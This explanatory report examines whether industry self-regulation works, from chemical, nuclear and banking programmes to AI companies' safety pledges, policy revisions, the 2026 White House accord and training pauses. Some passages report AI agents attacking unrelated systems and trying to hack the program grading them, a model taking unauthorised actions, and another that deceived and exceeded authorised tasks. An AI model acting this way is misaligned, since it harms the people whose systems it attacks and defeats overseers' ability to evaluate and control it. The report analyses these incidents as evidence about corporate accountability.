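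Outside audits have a better record in ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. To be certified, a factory must review its environmental practices, assign responsibilities and plan how to correct problems. The benefit is mostly a good reputation with regulators, neighbours and customers. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per factory. Companies may declare their own compliance, but the organisation strongly encourages outside audits. Certified factories must renew their certificates every year.

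Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 US factories, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. On average, the factories spent 11.4 per cent of 2000 and 2001 in breach of air pollution rules, or nearly three months out of 24. Certification reduced this by an estimated 7.7 percentage points, or 1.8 months, though the true reduction could plausibly be anything from about a week to three and a half months.

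Because factories chose whether to join, Potoski and Prakash estimated each factory's likelihood of joining from its size, past compliance, inspection frequency and other traits, then adjusted the comparison for that likelihood. As their instrument, they used the amount a factory emitted, which they assumed affected compliance only by changing how likely the factory was to join. They argued that US air rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures, not quantities. The assumption is reasonable but not certain, since a factory with high emissions might also find the rules harder to follow. The results held up without it, though they then depended more on the statistical form of the model.

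Certification seems to have worked for ISO 14001 but not for Responsible Care, even though ISO 14001 looks weaker on paper. It admits companies with poor records, has no clear penalty for members that fall short, and doesn't require them to show that their compliance has improved. One possible reason is that the researchers measured different things. Potoski and Prakash measured compliance with laws that inspectors already enforced, so a manager who learned of a violation from an audit had a strong reason to fix it. The Responsible Care studies measured emissions and accidents, and a company could often do worse on those without breaking any law.

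Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) supports this explanation. Short and Toffel studied US factories subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to police themselves. Those that had promised were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

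Regular inspection and a threat made when a company signs therefore seem to have different effects. Selection may explain part of this, because a company that volunteers before anyone threatens it may already be more willing to obey the law. Even so, for an outsider, a promise made without a threat is better evidence of what the company will do than one made under threat.

### How nuclear plant owners policed one another

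In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year the American companies that owned nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another, and all of them joined.

Each owner had reason to care how the others ran their plants. The public and the government were unlikely to treat a second accident as one company's problem. The owners also insured their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, so they shared the cost of one another's damage. Suppose an accident would cost the plant's owner 100 and each of 25 other owners 20, through tougher rules, lost public support and higher premiums, for a total of 600. A repair that lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point is worth 1 to the plant's owner and 6 to the industry. If the repair costs 3, the owner won't make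 it unless the others apply pressure. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO's early years, describes their position well.

INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each plant roughly every two years. Some are permanent staff, and others are engineers on loan from other plants, who know where problems tend to go unnoticed. They spend two weeks on site, watching how the plant's staff work and testing them in a simulator. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). Once a year, INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room and shows them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it to the others on the spot.

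The owners' mutual insurer uses these grades to set premiums, charging less for better plants. An owner that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and might lose its cover. INPO can also suspend a member, but according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), it had never needed to.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can shut a plant down, backs up INPO. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO needed the NRC's help with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job, and followed up with letters, meetings and more inspections. The owner's response didn't satisfy them. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut, and when the owner proposed a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned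 it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO's influence in the industry grew afterwards, but peer pressure alone hadn't been enough at Peach Bottom.

The nuclear industry's safety record improved greatly. In the early 1980s a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year, and by 2007 most had none. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents both fell to about a seventh of their earlier levels. These are INPO's own figures, and they don't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. The NRC also tightened its oversight after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Universal membership removes the selection problem, but because every owner joined at about the same time, researchers have no non-members to compare with members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note the same difficulty for programmes in other concentrated industries.

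The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it, and has faulted some of its inspections for lack of rigour. In 2002, after more than two decades of industry peer inspection, the top of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio turned out to have deteriorated badly. INPO blamed weaknesses in the plant's safety culture. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential, which may make owners more candid but means the public cannot check the grades.

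### A pledge that members could leave

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 under the United Nations Environment Programme. Its members pledged to align their lending and investment with net-zero carbon emissions by 2050. At its peak, the alliance had nearly 150 members, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Joining helped a bank's reputation immediately, while most of the sacrifices it had pledged to make were years away.

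Banks began to leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election on a promise to expand oil and gas production. The big American banks went first, beginning with Goldman Sachs in December, and Canadian banks followed in January 2025. Some US lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law (Reuters, *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations*, 2025). In April the alliance gave banks more flexibility in setting climate targets (Argus Media, *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative*, 2025), but the departures continued and spread to Japan, Australia and Europe. HSBC and Barclays left that summer. In late August the alliance suspended its work and asked the remaining members to vote on its future. On 3 October 2025 it announced that they had voted to end it as a membership body, and it closed immediately. Its guidance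 remained available to any bank.

Barclays said it left because most of the global banks had gone and the alliance no longer had the membership to support its plans. When members reason this way, one departure can lead to many more. In a group of ten banks, for example, the first might leave under political pressure. If the second will stay only while there are ten members, the third only while there are at least nine, and so on, every bank ends up leaving. But if the second is content with nine, no other bank leaves. Many foreign banks do business in the United States, so political pressure may also account for some of the later departures. That makes it hard to tell how much of the collapse was a chain reaction.

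Banks could leave the alliance without abandoning its aims. Wells Fargo also dropped its climate targets, but Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* reports that the other five major American banks still had theirs. The article judged those targets too weak and said that banks had continued to finance new fossil fuel projects. Membership in the alliance had therefore never been a good guide to what a bank would do. An economist at the Dutch bank Triodos concluded that only the force of law would be enough, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Triodos chief economist calls for robust regulation beyond voluntary standards*.

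Unlike nuclear companies, which risked their insurance if they left INPO, banks could leave the alliance whenever membership became inconvenient. American politicians also pushed banks to leave, whereas the government's power pushed nuclear companies to stay in INPO. An AI company that joins a collective pledge mainly to please the current government may leave when the government changes.

### What the more successful programmes had in common

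| Programme | Who checked | What a company could lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | The company itself | Membership, in theory | No faster cuts in pollution, though probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside certifiers | Certification | No detectable further improvement |
| ISO 14001 | Usually outside auditors, with government inspectors checking legal compliance | Its certificate, and fines for breaking the law | Somewhat better legal compliance |
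| INPO | Peers from other plants, and the NRC | Standing with peers, insurance, executives' jobs, permission to operate | Large safety gains, with no comparison group |

Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care with Lenox, lists three features of effective programmes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*: pressure on members from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum where members can revise the rules. Responsible Care always held plenty of meetings and had outside certifiers from 2005, but emissions still didn't fall measurably faster. This suggests that checking does little unless a bad result has consequences for the company. INPO and ISO 14001 both operated alongside a regulator that could impose them.

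The inference is only moderately strong, because it rests on a handful of programmes that differ in many other ways. INPO's success could owe as much to its small membership as to its inspections, and nobody has been able to test the features separately. The evidence is stronger on what isn't enough, because the Responsible Care studies used different methods to account for which companies chose to join and still didn't find that members cut pollution faster.

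Nuclear plant owners also had an advantage that AI companies lack. When INPO began, regulation limited competition between electricity companies, so one that spent more on safety was unlikely to lose customers to another. Owners kept sharing safety information even after some of them began to compete, but telling a rival about a faulty valve gives it very little advantage, while an AI company that holds back a model may lose its lead.

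## Have AI companies kept their earlier safety promises?

When AI companies made their first safety promises, no regulator backed them up the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Between 2018 and early 2026, the companies mostly promised testing, security and disclosure, which are much smaller sacrifices than stopping work. A few promises did cover stopping. OpenAI and Anthropic both rewrote theirs, and the changes help show how far outsiders could have relied on the originals.

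### Scoring the White House commitments

The eight commitments that the White House obtained in 2023 came with no way to check whether companies kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues tried to check this for the 15 original signatories and Apple, which joined in 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and gave a company a point for each item if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised. Two of the team separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

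The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple scored lowest with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. Small gaps mean little, since a single item accounts for the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They averaged 17 per cent, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 per cent. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for labelling AI-made sound and images, but half of the companies got the points without making any. All sixteen had described what their models could do, which also helps to promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic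 could point to an arrangement for sharing safety information with the government.

The scores are based on public evidence, so a score of 53 per cent doesn't mean that companies kept 53 per cent of their promises. A zero means only that Wang's team didn't find enough public evidence, and seven of the eight commitments didn't require companies to publish any. A company with excellent security may have good reasons not to publicise it. The scores could also be too high, because the team gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

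The study also has no comparison group, so it has the same selection problem as the research on Responsible Care. The earliest signatories scored best, but Wang's team suspects that these companies' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

### Frameworks due by February 2025

The Seoul undertaking of May 2024 required each signatory to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy that specifies which model capabilities trigger which safeguards or which halt. Sixteen companies signed at first. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists large American companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with Mistral in Europe, G42 in the Middle East, and Naver, Samsung and Zhipu in Asia. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) later added more names, bringing the total to twenty.

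More than half of the companies that promised to publish safety frameworks had published at least a draft by the spring of 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, before they made the promise. xAI, Elon Musk's company, had only a draft by the deadline, and it covered only future models, not those it already offered. xAI promised a revised version within three months and took about six. California's SB 53 has since made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers, so publishing one is no longer much evidence of whether a company keeps its word.

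The companies' harder promise was not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. The law firm Freshfields explains that each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable. A company can therefore keep its promise by raising its threshold, and nobody has the authority to rule that the new threshold is too high.

Whether a company has kept a promise to publish safety reports can depend on what counts as a public release. Under the White House commitments, Google had promised these reports for significant new public releases. On 25 March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to the public without one. It published a short report on 16 April. Google said that the March version was experimental and that it publishes reports once a model is generally available. But within days of the launch, anyone with a free account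 could use the model. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul undertaking.

The delay was short, and outsiders noticed it immediately because they could see that the model was available without its report. Still, a company that had pledged to withhold a model could use the same argument to release it to millions of people and call the release an experiment.

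### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute means computing power). The promise was more precise than most AI safety promises of the period, but it turned out not to be precise enough.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never got anything close to the 20 per cent of computing power that OpenAI had promised, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). One of them said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the fourth year. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary and so a weaker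 source, puts the actual share at between one and two per cent, often on the oldest hardware.

The promise was ambiguous enough to allow a fourfold difference in computing power. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023. The effort would get 20 units in each of the four years on a generous reading, but only 5 on a stingy one. If OpenAI's total had grown tenfold by 2026, it could still say it had kept its promise while giving the effort half a per cent of its computing power that year.

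OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned. In a letter to US senators that summer, the company said the promise had always covered safety work across the whole company, and that it was still keeping it. The 2023 wording just about allows that reading. The four-year period also runs until July 2027, so nobody can strictly prove a breach yet. But OpenAI made the promise when it announced the team, and the team clearly didn't get the resources most people thought it had been given. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing how much computing power its safety work has used.

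The breach took about ten months to detect, and it would have taken longer if employees hadn't talked. They spoke anonymously. Departing staff had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their shares if they criticised the company, though Altman said he hadn't known about this provision and that OpenAI had never used it.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's leaders, voted to remove Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, the company fell further short of its promise after the promise's strongest supporter inside the company lost influence, which outsiders reading the original announcement had no way to anticipate.

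### OpenAI's conditions for stopping

OpenAI's 2018 charter suggested that its promise to assist a safety-conscious rival, quoted earlier, might apply when the rival had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". But the charter didn't say who would estimate those odds. Many people in the industry now expect AGI within a few years, yet OpenAI still competes with Anthropic and Google. The charter doesn't require OpenAI to explain why, or to consider by any particular date whether either rival qualifies.

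OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, started with a firmer rule. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI said it would deploy only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing only those it rated "high" or lower. In April 2025 it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and that its adjustment wouldn't meaningfully add to them, and would announce the adjustment publicly.

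A reasonable argument for this exception is that one company's restraint protects people less once a dangerous capability is on the market. But if several companies adopt the same exception, one careless release can lead them all to loosen their rules, one after another. A similar chain reaction may have broken up the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. OpenAI has to announce any adjustment, so others would at least be able to see it happening.

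### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had come closest to promising to pause alone. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). As written, the promise required Anthropic to pause even if OpenAI and Google carried on.

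In October 2024, Anthropic retained its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but loosened several rules around it, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had left its teams too little time to improve their tests. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help would now prompt further tests instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards.

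In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. On 14 May it decided that its level 3 security didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under level 3 protections.

Anthropic gave reasons for these changes, and some are persuasive. It also added thresholds during the same period, including one for AI that could speed up AI research. But a policy that the company can revise a week before it applies is weak evidence of what the company will do when following it becomes inconvenient.

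On 24 February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause alone, 29 months after making it. Version 3 of the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and the company wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

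A narrower set of conditional pledges replaced the old promise. They cover "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic now promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
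| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk | To delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| Competitors are close, and their safeguards are weak or unknown | No delay, though it says it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The third situation is the race that people worry about most. In the first, Anthropic promises to wait only while it can do so without losing the lead. Its promise for the second could do more good, because it would let careful companies hold one another to a standard, but each would need strong evidence about the others' safeguards. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

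Critics and defenders disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. In the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a supporter who had pushed for the policy change pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't adopt similar commitments. The supporter also admitted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One critic replied in the LessWrong comments on the essay that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding in this sense more than a dozen times, and had said outsiders should hold the company to it.

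In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but that breaking them officially now had more integrity than breaking them silently later. He also reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely considered the commitments broken, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

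Both sides have a point. Anthropic openly used a power it had always reserved and, by its own account, was not yet facing the problem it gave as its reason. That is better conduct than the UCSF laboratory's in 1977. But the promise was much weaker than the people who relied on it had thought, including those who took jobs at Anthropic because of it. And the difference between breaking a promise and withdrawing it matters little for judging credibility. Outsiders had wanted to know whether Anthropic would stop when stopping would hurt it and its rivals kept going. Before it faced that choice, the company declined to promise that it would stop.

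Anthropic has a better record on smaller goals. Under version 3 it publishes a roadmap of safety targets, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. One target was to develop an internal way to find gaps in its models' safeguards that worked at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this target in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic assessed its own work, and meeting the target also helped it sell safer products, so this is at most weak evidence of what it would do if a promise required it to give up its lead.

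### The threshold of November 2026

Less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had reached the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The announcement came in an amendment to its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the filing. On 2 November Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it wrote that it had.

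A company can cross this threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or the company could "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the normal rate, probably because AI was doing more of the research, and with further acceleration likely. Anthropic defines the doubling as two years' progress in one. If improvements in computing power and methods normally make training 9 times as effective each year, the doubled rate would make it 81 times (9 × 9) as effective each year.

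Anthropic relied on the second route, basing its decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build rather than on what it had observed in current ones. This is a sensible way to use a warning threshold, because by the time an acceleration shows up in test scores, the research behind it is already finished. But it makes the decision hard for anyone else to check. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

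According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers move faster.

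The timing is also disputed. In August Anthropic had reported an acceleration below the threshold of a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculates that the figures in the private version of the August report imply a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still lean towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold by mid-July. Because the best outside estimate could be anything from 1.3 to 3, the company has to use its own judgement to decide when the threshold applies.

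The policy did not require Anthropic to pause. Its plan for this threshold consists of five things:

- ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers
- central records of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models
- systematic tests of its models' behaviour and inclinations
- the internal search for ways around its safeguards, which it had already brought up to standard in October
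- public risk reports on all of this, with at least one disinterested outside reviewer

Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so after the August report the next is due by February 2027. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' AI would be dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report.

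Its recommendations for the whole industry at the same threshold are much more demanding. Under them, a developer should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state could not steal its models and use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises only to do research towards that level of security. The 2025 version of the policy also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, but Anthropic still promised then not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It would have had to show that its safeguards were adequate or stop. Announcing that it had met the threshold in November 2026 therefore committed the company to much less than the same announcement would have a year earlier.

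Some critics wanted Anthropic to stop anyway. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group he chairs, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz had already concluded from the first version of the filing that Anthropic wouldn't slow down on its own.

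The pledge to delay while in the lead might still apply. The day before the announcement, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't appear to meet the threshold, so the pledge would depend on whether a model that does is imminent. Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, which is hard to imagine with OpenAI and Google so close. In the filing, it said only that it was "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold and that further reports would follow.

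## What did AI companies pledge in 2026, and what have they done?

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had by then spent two months urging the industry to slow down, and several of his rivals had publicly agreed with him. That autumn, AI companies also signed an accord with the US president, shelved a model and delayed a training run, so outsiders could compare executives' statements about restraint with what their companies gave up.

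### From a staff petition to a three-step plan

In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. The company promised to help build the systems that a credible pause would need, but gave no details. OpenAI argued the same week that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" should set the rules.

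Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind were among the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. As company leaders, they could have slowed their own companies at least a little instead of petitioning the government, but they wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a better reason for signing than the hope that the US government would act. He wrote that the statement helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate, and that he wanted them to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Such common knowledge helps if each company would hold back as long as the others did (a stag hunt), but not if each would rather race whatever the others did (a prisoner's dilemma). A company that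 planned to race could also let its staff sign, so their signatures don't show that it would hold back.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies spent the time on safety.

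He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

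In an essay about slowing down, Anthropic committed unconditionally only to the first step, which lets outsiders watch a company but doesn't slow it down. This commitment was not a restraint pledge, though it could make a later one easier to check. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress."

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay the same day. Their support was encouraging, since a joint slowdown is impossible if the leading companies oppose it. But the endorsements weren't binding, and none of the three promised, by agreeing that everyone should slow down, to do so if others don't.

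### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of control:

| Layer | Who is responsible | What they do |
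|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's developers | Monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, and keep them from hacking into other systems |
| 2 | An internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the company's board | Receive reports from the other three, and make sure that problems get fixed |

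The accord describes the first layer as "robust internal controls", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves open whether Congress or regulators should eventually turn these measures into law, but the companies committed to them regardless. The accord created no new legal requirements, penalties or enforcer. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

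None of the four layers requires a company to delay anything. If an auditor finds that a control has failed, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, which must make sure the company fixes the control, but the company can keep training in the meantime. The accord resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme after 2005, when outside certification brought no measurable improvement.

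Londono (2026) judged the accord more favourably in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calling it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that left other questions unanswered. That is a fair judgement if the aim is to manage risk better. Few companies want their models to break into other people's computers, so they have their own reasons to keep this part of the accord.

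In December, the six companies added deadlines to the accord. They agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). From 1 January, anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. Hiring an auditor is the easiest part of the promise, and outsiders will still need to know what the auditor found.

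### What companies held back before November

According to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), Anthropic had already paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents came to light in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Among leading AI companies, Anthropic was the second to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

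The pause probably cost Anthropic a good deal, and it shows that the company would interrupt training after an accident. But it became public only afterwards, so it wasn't a pledge, and rivals couldn't slow down in response.

In September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

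Giving up a planned release is a sacrifice, and outsiders could see that the model hadn't gone on sale. But customers don't want a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so even a company that cared only about profit might have withheld it. Outsiders can therefore learn less from the decision about how OpenAI would treat a model that was dangerous but well behaved. They also couldn't easily see whether OpenAI kept using GPT-6.1 Astra in its own research.

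The Chinese company Moonshot weakened a model instead of delaying it. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement, and the new model was still far better at hacking than the previous one.

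Moonshot's restraint is easier to check than most because the company published the model's weights on 4 November, so anyone can test them. But outsiders can't test the stronger version it withheld. Publishing the weights also makes the restraint less effective, since other people can train the model further and may be able to restore some of the missing skill.

### What Anthropic delayed in November

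On 30 November Amodei announced several delays in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One concerned training and another concerned release, and press reports sometimes confused them.

Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect its weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

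The release delay has no fixed length. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused "the general release of new frontier models" until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. As worded, the pause covers broad public access to new models. It doesn't cover models that customers already have, and it lets Anthropic give selected partners early access, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also decides when the classifiers are good enough. It had separately delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

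Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay could use up nearly half of it. But if progress is now twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, Anthropic could stop completely for six weeks a year and still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it would have made in 92 at the old rate. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times the old rate, those 46 weeks would still equal about 60. The delay could give Anthropic time to fix a particular security weakness, but it wouldn't return the company to its earlier pace.

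Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day. Other news may have contributed to the rise. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend. The rise therefore doesn't show that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, and Anthropic couldn't have known how the market would react. But if investors reward companies for announcing delays, insincere companies will announce them too.

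Anthropic also had critics to win back. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

Readers of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the pause was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would be egregious and that someone would blow the whistle.

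A third reader expected Amodei to keep his word unless superintelligence was only a few months away, because cheating earlier would lose trust for very little gain. If that is right, keeping this promise until January will be weak evidence of what Anthropic would do when superintelligence is that close.

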